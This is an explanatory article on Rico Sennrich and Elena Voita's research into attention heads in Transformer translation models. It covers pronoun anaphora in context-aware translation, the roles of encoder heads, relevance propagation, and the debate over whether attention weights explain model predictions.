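# Rico Sennrich and Elena Voita's Research on Attention Heads in Translation Models

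## What did Sennrich and Voita study, and how does attention work?

Rico Sennrich and Elena Voita work on natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Between 2018 and 2021 they wrote eight papers together, seven of them with Ivan Titov, on neural machine translation (NMT), translation by a neural network trained on pairs of sentences in two languages. The two best known concern attention, the mechanism by which such a network combines information from different words. In 2018 the group found that a translation model links pronouns to the nouns they refer to. In 2019 they studied attention heads, the components that carry out attention, in the half of the model that reads the source sentence. They found that a few specialized heads contribute most there, and that the model still translates well without most of the others.

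Voita did her PhD at the University of Edinburgh under Titov and Sennrich. For the first two years she was also a research scientist at Yandex, the Russian search company, where she worked closely with the Yandex Translate team, according to Facebook's fellowship page, *Elena Voita*. Sennrich taught at Edinburgh from 2017 to 2022 and held a professorship in Zurich from 2019, according to his University of Zurich CV. Pavel Serdyukov of Yandex co-wrote the 2018 attention paper, and David Talbot and Fedor Moiseev, also of Yandex, co-wrote the 2019 one. The papers do not list who contributed which idea.

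### The joint papers

Four of the papers start from a practical defect in the translation systems of the time, which translated each sentence separately and so lost any information it depended on from the sentence before. Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, gave a model the previous sentence as well and found that the model used it mostly to help translate pronouns. Müller, Rios, Voita and Sennrich (2018), in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, collected 12,000 difficult cases of English "it", which German translates as *er*, *sie* or *es*.

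Context matters for more than pronouns. In *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (2019), Voita, Sennrich and Titov asked annotators to judge pairs of consecutive sentences translated from English into Russian. In 7% of the pairs, each translation was good by itself but the two did not fit together. The most common cause (37%) was deixis, words such as "you" whose translation depends on who is speaking to whom. Omitted words accounted for 29% and inconsistent wording, such as two versions of the same name, for 14%. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Repair for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), they then built a second model to correct such clashes in finished translations. They trained it only on text in the target language.

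The other four papers are about the model itself. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues measured what each attention head contributes and removed most of the heads. Voita, Sennrich and Titov wrote the other three. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) compared a translation model with two kinds of language model and found that the training task determines which information about a word is kept from layer to layer. The translation model keeps most of the word's identity. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) measured how much each translated word depends on the source sentence relative to the translation so far, and found that models trained on more data rely more on the source. The last paper, *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering* (2021), found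 that a model first learns to model the target language, then to translate roughly word by word, and only then to rearrange words in more complicated ways.

The idea that connects this research comes from Voita's Edinburgh thesis, *Methods for natural language processing*. Older, statistical translation systems consisted of separate parts that people had designed and could inspect, such as one for fluency in the target language and another for translating words. A neural network's components have no such labels, but Voita argues that some of them take on similar roles anyway, such as tracking syntax or resolving a pronoun.

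### Encoder, decoder and BLEU

Both attention papers study the Transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced and first tried out on translation. It has two halves. The encoder reads the source sentence and turns every word into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the standard model, that represents the word in its context. The decoder writes the translation one word at a time. At each step it estimates the probability of every possible next word $y_i$ given the source sentence $X$ and the words already written, $p(y_i \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$. (Strictly speaking the units are tokens: common words stay whole and rare ones fall into pieces.)

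The encoder and decoder each have six layers. In an encoder layer, attention first passes information between the word vectors, and then a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the original vector instead of replacing it, so a word's vector still passes through the layer when researchers switch off a component. Earlier translation networks were recurrent, which means they processed a sentence one position at a time, and information from a distant word had to pass through every position in between. Attention connects any two positions in one step, and the computer can process all positions of a source sentence at once.

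Researchers mostly measure translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine translation and a human reference. In 2017, the Transformer scored 28.4 on a standard English–German test, a little over 2 points more than the best earlier systems, so a difference of a tenth of a point is very small.

A change inside a model can also alter its translations in ways a reader would notice without changing its BLEU score much. In the paper on repairing translations, Voita and colleagues compared an ordinary sentence-by-sentence system with an earlier context-aware model of their own. Their BLEU scores were nearly the same, 33.91 for the ordinary system and 33.86 for the context-aware one. Yet on a test of whether the Russian "you" stays consistently formal or informal across sentences, the ordinary system preferred the right translation in 50.0% of cases and the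 context-aware one in 81.6%.

### The attention formula

Attention starts by making three vectors for every word, multiplying the word's current vector by three learned matrices. Two of them, the query and the key, serve for matching: the better the query of one word matches the key of another, the more information passes from the second word to the first. The third, the value, is the information that passes. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

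$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, 64 in the standard model.

To compute the new representation of "chase" in the sentence "dogs chase cats", the model takes the dot product of the query for "chase" with each word's key, multiplying the two entry by entry and summing the results. Suppose this gives 16 for "dogs", 8 for "chase" itself and 0 for "cats". Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ turns these into scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises the constant *e* to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their total of 11.11. This produces attention weights, which always sum to 1, of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new representation is 0.67 times the value of "dogs", plus 0.24 times the value of "chase", plus 0.09 times the value of "cats".

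Without the division, the scores in the example would be 16, 8 and 0, and "dogs" would get more than 99.9% of the weight. Dot products tend to grow with the number of entries in the vectors, $d_k$. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the softmax's gradients, which the network uses to learn, extremely small.

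### Why there are many heads

One run of this computation gives each word one weighted average. A verb may need its subject, its object and the word next to it, and a single average blends them. The Transformer therefore runs several attention mechanisms side by side in each layer, each with its own learned matrices. These are the attention heads. The standard model has eight per layer, and the layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, $W^O$:

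$$\text{MultiHead}(Q,K,V)=\text{Concat}(\text{head}_1,\dots,\text{head}_8)\,W^{O}$$

Each head works with vectors of 64 entries instead of 512, so eight small heads need about as much computation as one large one. Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads while holding the computation constant. On their English–German development set, one head scored 24.9 BLEU, eight and sixteen heads both scored 25.8, and thirty-two scored 25.4. Because each model was trained from the start with a given number of heads, the comparison doesn't show whether all eight heads are still necessary after training.

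The same formula serves in three places, and the difference lies only in where the queries, keys and values come from.

| Kind of attention | Queries from | Keys and values from | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | source sentence | source sentence | 6 layers × 8 = 48 |
| Decoder self-attention | translation so far | translation so far | 6 layers × 8 = 48 |
| Decoder-encoder attention | translation so far | encoder's output | 6 layers × 8 = 48 |

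That makes 144 heads in all. In decoder self-attention, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because otherwise the network would have access during training to the word it has to predict. Decoder-encoder attention, also called cross-attention, is the only path from the source sentence to the translation. The 2019 paper deals mainly with the 48 heads of encoder self-attention, whose purpose is the least obvious of the three types.

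### Reading a model from its attention weights

By 2018, one popular way to look inside a translation model was probing, which tests whether the model's internal representations encode grammar. Belinkov's (2018) doctoral thesis, for example, investigated what linguistic information deep learning models represent. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal vectors. High accuracy suggests that the vectors contain that information, but Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, point out that probes can reach similar accuracy on genuine linguistic labels and on random ones. They also note that accuracy is not substantially higher for trained representations than for randomly initialized ones. Even a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

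Attention weights seemed more direct. They are part of the model's own computation, and anyone can print them as a grid with one row per word. Vaswani and colleagues included several such pictures in their appendix. In the fifth encoder layer, many heads connect the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase, and two heads appear to help resolve what "its" refers to. These examples are suggestive, but they don't show how often a head behaves this way or what would happen to the translation if it stopped.

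Studies that went beyond individual examples had to condense the attention weights, since the encoder alone produces 48 grids of them for every sentence. They usually averaged over the heads or kept only the largest weight. In their 2019 paper, Voita and colleagues objected to both methods, arguing that heads differ in importance and that condensing them hides what each one does. The studies they cited as using these methods included their own 2018 paper, in which they averaged over the heads, and one led by Gongbo Tang that Sennrich also co-wrote.

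Averaging the weights across heads hides differences between them. If one of eight heads gives a word a weight of 0.8 and the other seven give it 0, the average is 0.1, the same as if all eight had given it 0.1. Taking the largest weight avoids this, but it may pick out a head whose output the rest of the network hardly uses.

Even when we look at one head at a time, a large weight does not prove that the model depends on the word. A word's contribution is its weight times its value, and the grid shows only the weight. Suppose the values in "dogs chase cats" were single numbers: 0.1 for "dogs", 1 for "chase" and 5 for "cats". The contributions would then be about 0.07, 0.24 and 0.45, so "cats", which has the smallest weight, would contribute the most.

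The 2018 experiments already showed signs of this. When Voita and colleagues examined attention to the previous sentence, they found that most of it went to the markers for the beginning and end of that sentence, which carry no content. They hypothesized that this let the model take no information from the context, since attention weights must sum to 1 and so cannot all be zero. They also found that the model attended to the context far more for short sentences than for long ones, although having the context did not improve BLEU disproportionately more for short sentences.

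Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, concluded that the weights are a poor guide to which source word a translated word corresponds to, but that they still largely explain what the model predicts. They measured how much a prediction depends on the source and on the translation so far without using the weights. They added random noise to the word vectors of each separately and recorded how much the probability of the predicted word varied.

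## Does a translation model learn what a pronoun refers to?

English uses "it" for almost any object, but a translator into Russian has to choose between masculine *on*, feminine *ona*, neuter *ono* and plural *oni*, depending on the Russian noun that "it" stands for. Past-tense verbs and adjectives have to match too. The noun is often in the previous sentence, as in an example from the 2018 paper where "it" refers to "heart". The Russian word for heart, *serdtse*, is neuter, but a system that translates each sentence separately can't use the previous sentence to choose the pronoun.

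Linguists call this kind of backward reference anaphora, and the earlier expression, here "heart", the antecedent. Voita and colleagues gave a translation model the previous sentence and checked whether it would learn to find antecedents without training examples that marked them.

### One path for the context

The simplest way to give a Transformer more context is to join the previous sentence to the current one as a single input. Information can then pass between the two sentences in all six encoder layers, which makes it hard to trace which sentence it came from. The 2018 model allows information to pass between them in only one place.

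A second encoder reads the previous sentence. It shares its first five layers with the encoder for the current sentence, because two fully separate encoders had not worked well in preliminary experiments. A special marker at the start of the context sentence lets the shared layers distinguish the two. The sentences meet only in the last layer of the source encoder. There, each word of the current sentence gets one vector from attention to its own sentence, $c^{\text{self}}$, and another from attention to the context encoder's output, $c^{\text{context}}$. A gate then mixes the two:

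$$g=\sigma\left(W_g\,[c^{\text{self}},c^{\text{context}}]+b_g\right)$$

$$c=g\odot c^{\text{self}}+(1-g)\odot c^{\text{context}}$$

The model learns the matrix $W_g$ and the vector $b_g$. The function $\sigma$ turns every entry of the result into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose one entry is 2 in the first vector and −1 in the second, and the gate is 0.9. The mixed value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. With a gate of 1, the context would have no effect on this entry.

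The decoder is the standard one and receives only the mixture, so anything the translation takes from the previous sentence must have passed through this one attention layer. The layer's weights show which context words each source word drew on, but they are an incomplete record. Voita and colleagues averaged them over the heads and did not analyze the gate, which can hold back a context word's information even when that word has a large weight.

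### What the context improved

The training data were 2 million examples from OpenSubtitles2018, a public collection of film and television subtitles. The previous subtitle counted as context if it appeared within seven seconds of the current one. The test set was 10,000 examples from films that were not in the training data.

| Model | Context during the test | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | none | 29.46 |
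| Standard Transformer, sentences joined | previous sentence | 29.53 |
| Context encoder | previous sentence | 30.14 |
| Context encoder, trained on next sentences | next sentence | 29.31 |
| Context encoder, trained on previous sentences | random sentence | 29.69 |

The context encoder scored about 0.7 points higher than the standard model. Giving it the next sentence instead of the previous one brought no gain. Both sentences should indicate the topic about equally well, so the benefit probably doesn't come from knowing the topic. For the last row, Voita and colleagues took the model trained on real context and tested it with the context sentences shuffled. The score fell most of the way back to the standard model's, so the trained model does use the content of the previous sentence.

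"It" drew more on the context than any other word in the test set. On average, 0.376 of its attention went to context words, not counting punctuation and the boundary markers that the model seemed to use when no context was needed. "Yours", "you" and "I" also ranked high. Russian has several forms of "you", and although "I" is unambiguous, a Russian past-tense verb after it shows the speaker's gender. "Yes", "yeah" and "well" were also in the top ten, which is harder to explain by ambiguity. These words mostly open short sentences, and they dropped out of the list when the researchers ignored the first word of each sentence.

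The group then used CoreNLP, a program that links pronouns to their antecedents, to collect sentences in which "it" refers to a noun in the previous sentence. On these, BLEU rose by 2.2 points, three times as much as on the general test set. The gain depended heavily on the form in the human translation:

| Form of "it" in the reference | Without context | With context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 26.9 | 27.2 | +0.3 |
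| Feminine | 21.8 | 26.6 | +4.8 |
| Neuter | 22.1 | 24.0 | +1.9 |
| Plural | 18.2 | 22.5 | +4.3 |

Without context, the model tends to use the masculine pronoun, which is more frequent, so it is often right when the answer is masculine and context has little to correct. When the answer is feminine or plural (the Russian word for "money" is plural, for instance), the masculine pronoun is wrong, and the verbs and adjectives that agree with it are likely to be wrong too. Correcting the pronoun can therefore fix several words, which helps explain the large differences in BLEU. The paper gives no reason why the neuter gained less than the feminine.

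The model's input doesn't include the Russian translation of the previous sentence, so to choose the right form of the pronoun, the model must have learned from translation alone which gender the Russian equivalent of an English noun usually has.

### Does the attention find the antecedent?

These gains suggest that the model uses the antecedent, but they don't show that its attention identifies the antecedent. To test this, Voita and colleagues measured how often the context word with the largest attention weight was part of the antecedent that CoreNLP had found. They compared the result with those of simple rules, such as always choosing the last noun.

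Across all the "it" cases, attention agreed with CoreNLP 69% of the time, the same as choosing a random noun and slightly less than choosing the last noun (72%). But most of these context sentences contain only one noun, so a rule that always picks a noun will pick the right one, whereas attention may be strongest on a verb. The cases with more than one noun are the informative ones, and there attention agreed with CoreNLP 58% of the time, compared with 52% for the last noun and 40% for a random noun.

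CoreNLP makes mistakes too, so the group had people mark the antecedent in 500 of the examples. In 79% of these, or about 395, the annotators found a noun in the context that "it" referred to. On those examples, attention was right in 72% of cases and CoreNLP in 77%, while choosing the last noun was right in 54%. With so few examples, the 5-point difference between attention and CoreNLP could be chance, but the 18-point difference between attention and choosing the last noun could not. Attention and CoreNLP mostly failed on different sentences, and both were wrong in only 4% of cases. In the "heart" example, attention found the antecedent and CoreNLP missed it.

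This is good evidence that the model learned something like anaphora resolution, at least for cases of this kind. All 500 examples came from sentences where CoreNLP had linked "it" to a noun, so they provide little evidence about pronouns whose antecedent is harder to detect.

### Could the gains come from noise?

The same design improved pronoun translation much less in German. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* tests whether a model gives the correct German translation a higher probability than two copies with the wrong pronoun. Its test cases are known as ContraPro. The context-aware model passed in 49% of cases and a standard Transformer in 47%. Where the antecedent was outside the sentence, the figures were 43% and 41%. The gap was wider, at 75% to 70%, when the antecedent was in the same sentence and no context was necessary. The context-aware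 model's BLEU scores on two news test sets were 0.7 and 1.1 points higher than the standard Transformer's. The training data came from a news translation task, which may have made subtitle pronouns harder to learn, but most of the BLEU gain must have come from something other than pronouns.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed one in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?* They argued that a context encoder works partly by adding noise during training. Noise can keep a network from memorizing its training data, and engineers often add it, for example through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. Li and colleagues trained models with the real previous sentence, random words, or one fixed sentence as context. Their experiments included the English–Russian data from 2018. In the design closest to the 2018 model, the scores with light dropout were 30.9 for real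 context, 30.7 for random words and 30.8 for the fixed sentence, against 30.3 for a model without context. With stronger dropout, all four scored 31.1. Adding random numbers directly to the encoder's output gave 31.3.

This result is compatible with the 2018 finding that random context lowered the score, because the two experiments changed the context at different stages. Voita and colleagues changed it only after training, which showed that a model trained on real context comes to depend on it. Li and colleagues changed it during training and found that a model can reach a similar BLEU score without any real context. In the 2018 experiment, 0.23 points of the gain remained with random context and 0.45 disappeared. These figures only roughly divide the gain between noise and content, since misleading context can also do harm.

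Noise is a poor explanation for the results on "it". Noise might improve a model in general, but it carries no information about whether the antecedent is feminine. If the model had just begun to guess the feminine more often, its translations of masculine cases should have become worse, but they improved slightly. The 2018 paper does not include a score for these sentences with shuffled context, which would have settled the matter. Li and colleagues measured only BLEU on general test sets, where ambiguous pronouns are rare.

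In *A Case Study on Context Encoding*, Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2023) trained English–German models with the two previous sentences as context, two random sentences, or a mixture. They then tested the models' pronoun accuracy on ContraPro with real context. Accuracy was 46% for both real and random training context and 47% for the mixtures. They concluded that a model can learn about links between sentences even from random context, and that the context encoder may therefore be more than a noise generator.

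However, the study reports no score for a model without context, so it is hard to call 46% good. The standard Transformer in the original ContraPro experiments scored 47%, and 41% where the antecedent was outside the sentence. The 2023 models scored between 39% and 41% in those cases. The training data differed, so the comparison is imprecise, but it gives no sign that any of these models used the context to choose pronouns. The result fits the noise explanation at least as well as the one Appicharla and colleagues prefer.

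### Changing the attention

Changing only the attention between a pronoun and its antecedent is a more precise test than shuffling the context, which changes everything the model could take from it. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) did this for one head at a time in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*. They set the head's attention to the antecedent at either 1% or 99% and measured how often the model preferred the right pronoun.

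They used two existing translation models, OPUS-MT and a small version of the multilingual NLLB-200, and trained them further on sentences joined to their context in both languages. In NLLB-200, one encoder head attended from the English pronoun to its antecedent, but changing its attention had no effect on German pronouns. For French, several encoder heads attended to the antecedent, but none affected the pronouns. But in OPUS-MT, accuracy fell when one such head could no longer attend to the antecedent.

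The largest effect came from a head in the last decoder layer of OPUS-MT, which connects the German pronoun to its German antecedent. Setting this attention to 1% lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and setting it to 99% raised accuracy by more than 5. The decoder plausibly matters most because the pronoun's gender depends on the German noun, not the English one. Mąka and colleagues then trained only this head to attend more to the antecedent. For sentences that contain their own antecedent, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 86.4%. Models that also read earlier sentences gained less, rising from 78.4% to 82.1% with one sentence of context and from 79.1% to 82.0% with three. BLEU hardly changed.

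The 2018 model uses only English context, so it has no comparable route through the decoder, and context can reach the translation only through its single attention layer. But Voita and colleagues observed the attention weights without changing them, so the claim that attention to "heart" produces the neuter form is still an inference. The context encoder's own layers pass information between all the words of the sentence before it reaches this attention layer, so some of the information about "heart" may be stored at a neighboring word or even a boundary marker.

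### Context beyond pronouns

For *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, annotators looked for clashes between sentences that were each translated well on their own. Anaphora, which includes pronouns like "it", caused only 6% of the clashes they found, far fewer than deixis, ellipsis (omitted words) or lexical cohesion (consistent wording). In one case of ellipsis, the system translated "We all did", meaning that everyone saw what happened, into the Russian for "We all wanted". In a case of lexical cohesion, the name Julia became *Dzhuliya* in one sentence and *Yuliya* in the next.

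In the 2019 model, a standard Transformer translates each sentence, then a second decoder revises the result using up to three previous sentences and their translations. The second decoder trained only on the quarter of the 6 million training examples that had context. In the tests, the model again has to choose between a correct translation and altered copies that are wrong only in context.

| Test | Standard model | Two-pass model |
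|---|---|---|
| Formal or informal "you" | 50.0% | 81.6% |
| Consistent names | 45.9% | 58.1% |
| Omitted verb | 28.4% | 80.0% |
| Word endings that depend on omitted words | 53.0% | 72.2% |
| BLEU | 32.40 | 32.38 |

Noise cannot explain gains like these. In the test on "you", each set of alternatives is symmetrical, so a model that ignores the context scores exactly 50% however well it translates. The 2019 paper did not examine attention, though, so it shows that context helps with these problems but not how the model uses it.

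### Pronouns in large language models

Large language models now do much of the translation once done by dedicated systems. They can read whole documents, but the smaller ones have not always used the context well. In *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) compared language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with a small Transformer trained to translate with context. The best language model had better overall English–German quality, with a BLEU score of 30.8 against 23.6. On the ambiguous pronouns of ContraPro, however, it produced the right pronoun only 35.5% of the time, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, while the small Transformer did so 56.2% of the time. These results may be understated because the scoring misses correct pronouns that appear in a different place in the sentence.

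Mohammed and Niculae also ran the experiment missing from the earlier dispute about noise. The small Transformer's pronoun accuracy was 56.2% with the real context, 41.7% without context, and 32.6% when random tokens replaced the context, so the improvement depended on what the earlier sentences contained. Besides the source, this model reads the previous translations, which show the gender directly.

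Larger models do much better. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, tested twelve language models on English–French pairs. The French word for "it" must match the gender of the noun used in the previous sentence, so if "river" is translated as *rivière*, the pronoun must be feminine, and if it is translated as *fleuve*, masculine. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right version in 90% of test cases with a simple prompt and in 97% when the prompt told it to reason step by step. NLLB-200 reached 64%. GPT-4 fell from 94% to 88% with the reasoning prompt.

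Translation models still make gender errors in 2026. *ConGA* (2026) found that two translation systems based on language models still mostly chose masculine forms when the English left a person's gender open. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, used texts where the gender was clear. Four open models with 8 to 22 billion parameters translated short English stories about one person, "he" or "she", and native speakers counted how many people each translation seemed to mention. In Russian, the count was right for 81% to 89% of the stories. Many errors came from a pronoun that switched gender partway through, which made one person seem like two. The model with the highest automatic quality score in Russian tied for the lowest accuracy on this test.

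## What do individual attention heads do?

In their 2019 paper on attention heads, Voita and colleagues examined each of the 48 encoder heads to find out which contribute most to the translation and which words each attends to. They trained standard Transformers to translate from English into Russian, German and French, each on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition. They trained another English–Russian model on 6 million pairs of subtitles.

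### How the paper ranked the heads

The simplest measure in the paper is a head's confidence, which is the largest attention weight the head assigns for each word, averaged over the words in a set of sentences. For example, a head whose largest weights for three words are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has a confidence of 0.8. The group left out the end-of-sentence marker because it is not a real word.

A confident head concentrates on one word at a time, but later layers may still make little use of its output. To measure a head's contribution, the group used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which other researchers had developed to show which pixels of an image led a classifier to its label. LRP starts from the model's output score and divides it backwards among the neurons that produced it (a neuron here is a single number in one of the network's vectors). The basic rule is conservation. In every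 layer, the relevance $R$ of all the neurons adds up to the output score $f$:

$$f=\dots=\sum_d R_d^{(l+1)}=\sum_d R_d^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

How much a neuron $u$ receives from a later neuron $v$ depends on its weight ratio, the fraction of $v$'s value that came from $u$:

$$w_{u\to v}=\frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'}W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

Here $W_{u,v}$ is the strength of the connection. If $u$ feeds several later neurons $z$, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each:

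$$r_u=\sum_z w_{u\to z}\,r_z$$

Suppose two heads contribute 3 and 1 to a total score of 4. Their weight ratios are 3/4 and 1/4, so their relevances are 3 and 1, which also add up to 4. In a real network, a head's output passes through many steps before it reaches the score. Suppose a neuron supplies half the input to a later neuron with a relevance of 2, and a quarter of the input to another with a relevance of 4. It receives a relevance of 1 from each, for a total of 2.

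In the 2019 paper, the starting score is that of the word the model ranks highest at each translation step. The group summed the relevance of all the neurons in a head and divided it by the total for the heads in that layer, which gives 0.75 and 0.25 in the example. They then averaged the result over all the steps in a development set.

The method has limits. It ignores non-linear activation functions, such as the one in the feed-forward network that turns negative values into zero. Because the shares in each layer add up to 1, they also can't be compared across layers. A head with a share of 0.4 in the first layer may matter much more or less to the translation than one with the same share in the sixth.

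In each layer, a few heads had much higher relevance than the rest. These were mostly the confident heads. The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence.

### Three roles

The group then looked at attention grids, mainly those of heads with high relevance, and noticed three patterns. They could therefore have missed regular behavior in the other heads, but they did turn each pattern into a criterion they could check automatically.

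A head is positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. That position was always the word just before or just after. The positional heads were largely the same heads that ranked highest in confidence and relevance, and all of them had a confidence above 0.8.

The 2019 paper ranks positional heads among the most important, and they were also among the last heads the group removed. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, mistakenly write that the paper found them to be among the least important.

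The second role is syntactic. A dependency relation connects two words of a sentence grammatically, for instance a verb and its object. The group ran the CoreNLP parser on 50,000 English sentences that the models had not trained on, and counted how often a head's largest weight connected two words in a given relation. Many relations usually hold between words at a fixed distance, so a purely positional head would often be right by accident. The group therefore called a head syntactic only if it was at least 10% more accurate than a rule that always picks the most common position. These are the results for the best head in the two English–Russian models:

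| From → to | WMT: head | WMT: fixed position | Subtitles: head | Subtitles: fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Subject → verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| Verb → object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Object → verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| Noun → adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adjective → noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Verb → adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |
| Adverb → verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

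The evidence is strong for objects and good for subjects, but mostly weak for adjectives, because an English adjective usually comes right before its noun and a positional head links the two almost as often. The paper doesn't specify whether the 10% threshold is relative or in percentage points. The head from adverb to verb (52 against 46) counts as syntactic only if the threshold is relative.

Subjects were easier to find in the subtitle model. The group hypothesized, but did not test, that this was because Russian verbs change with the person of the subject, which varies more in subtitles. In the WMT data, 91% of subjects are in the third person, compared with 47% in the subtitles, where "I" and "you" are common.

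These figures measure agreement with a parser, which can make mistakes. Every model also translated from English, where word order is fairly rigid and position and grammar therefore overlap a great deal, so the experiments can't show whether the same heads would form for a source language with freer word order.

The third role explains the exception in the first layer, where the head with by far the highest relevance in all four models gave the most attention to rare words. In subtitle sentences whose rarest word was not among the 500 most frequent, the head's largest weight fell on the rarest word 66% of the time and on one of the two rarest 83% of the time. In the WMT models, it fell on one of the two rarest in more than half of such sentences. The head's low confidence means that it spreads its attention over several words, even though the largest share tends to go to a rare one. The paper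 doesn't explain why this head matters so much.

### Do attention weights explain anything?

The three roles describe attention weights, and in 2019 researchers disagreed about how much such weights explain. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures, which estimate how strongly a small change in an input would affect the output. They also found very different weights that led to equivalent predictions. They argued that a model's attention does not explain its answer if the model would have given the same answer while attending to other words.

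In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed attention weights from trained text classifiers and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of documents neither changed the classifier's decision. This is probably partly because texts are redundant: several sentences of a text about sports may each be enough to identify the topic. They then removed weights one after another until the decision changed. For 10 of 16 models, removing weights in a gradient-based order took fewer removals than starting with the largest weights in more than half of the documents. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

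Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention weights correlate poorly with gradients but objected to Jain and Wallace's experiment with alternative weights, which searched for new weights separately for each text without changing the part of the model that computes them. When a classifier weighs 179 words to choose between two answers, many combinations of weights will lead to the same answer. Attention was hardly necessary in some of the tasks. On one set of news articles, a model with equal weights for all words scored 0.960 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.964 for the ordinary model.

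Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, though the new weights could not differ from the original ones as much as in the earlier experiment. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the original ones, they gave each set to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbors. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones. On one of the four tasks, a medical one, the new weights did as well as the original ones. They concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account that makes sense to people or a faithful one that reflects how the model reached its prediction.

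The models in this dispute were mostly recurrent classifiers with one or two attention layers, so the results don't transfer directly to a translation encoder with 48 heads. They do raise a doubt about one inference in the 2019 translation paper. Even if a head places its largest weight on a verb's object 78% of the time and has high relevance, neither measurement shows that the model uses the head to learn what the object is. The paper's LRP analysis traces relevance only as far as the head, not to the words it attended to. The objection applies less to the ranking of the heads, because relevance depends on a head's output and what later layers do with it, as well as on its attention weights.

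The same problem appears in current work on language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions that forbid a model to use a certain word. The forbidden word in the instruction received an average of 0.011 of the attention when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied, so attention did not distinguish failure from success. The paper warns that attention weights show where information is routed but do not directly show whether the model uses it. The figures are also averages over all heads, which could hide a difference in a few of them.

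### Replacing learned heads with fixed patterns

If positional heads account for much of what attention contributes, learning them may be unnecessary. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) tested this in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, citing the roles that the 2019 paper had identified. In every encoder layer, they replaced seven of the eight heads with fixed patterns and left one to learn as usual. Three of the patterns put all their weight on the current, previous or next word. The other four spread it over the earlier words, the later words, or the whole sentence with an emphasis on its end or its start.

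The pattern for earlier words skips the word just before the current one and weights the rest in proportion to the cube of their position. For the fifth word of a sentence, the first three words get weights in the ratio 1:8:27, or about 0.03, 0.22 and 0.75. A fixed head still learns its values, so training determines what information it passes on but not which words it comes from.

With 2.9 million training sentences, the BLEU scores were:

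| Heads in each encoder layer | English–German | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Eight learned | 25.02 | 30.99 |
| Seven fixed, one learned | 24.63 | 30.61 |
| Eight fixed | 24.64 | 30.56 |
| One learned | 23.87 | 30.17 |

The difference between eight learned heads and seven fixed ones was not statistically significant, but the fixed patterns were better when there was little training data. A Vietnamese–English model trained on 133,000 sentences improved from 26.15 to 29.16 with fixed patterns, presumably because it no longer had to learn from so few examples that neighboring words matter.

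Raganato and colleagues then masked one pattern at a time in all six encoder layers of the trained models. In the German–English model, masking the previous-word pattern lowered the score by 3.26 points, the earlier-words pattern by 2.85 and the next-word pattern by 1.36. Masking the learned head lowered it by only 0.78. These results support the 2019 paper's high ranking of positional heads without relying on LRP, although the model had few other heads to depend on.

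The result suggests that syntactic heads matter less for translation. None of the fixed patterns can link a verb to its object wherever the object appears, yet the models translated nearly as well as the standard model. They also made German verbs agree with their subjects as reliably, even when the learned head was masked. The decoder may have compensated, because masking the learned head did reduce agreement when the model had one decoder layer instead of six. The learned head also helped the model prefer the right translation of German words with several meanings, raising test accuracy from 81.6% to 83.4%.

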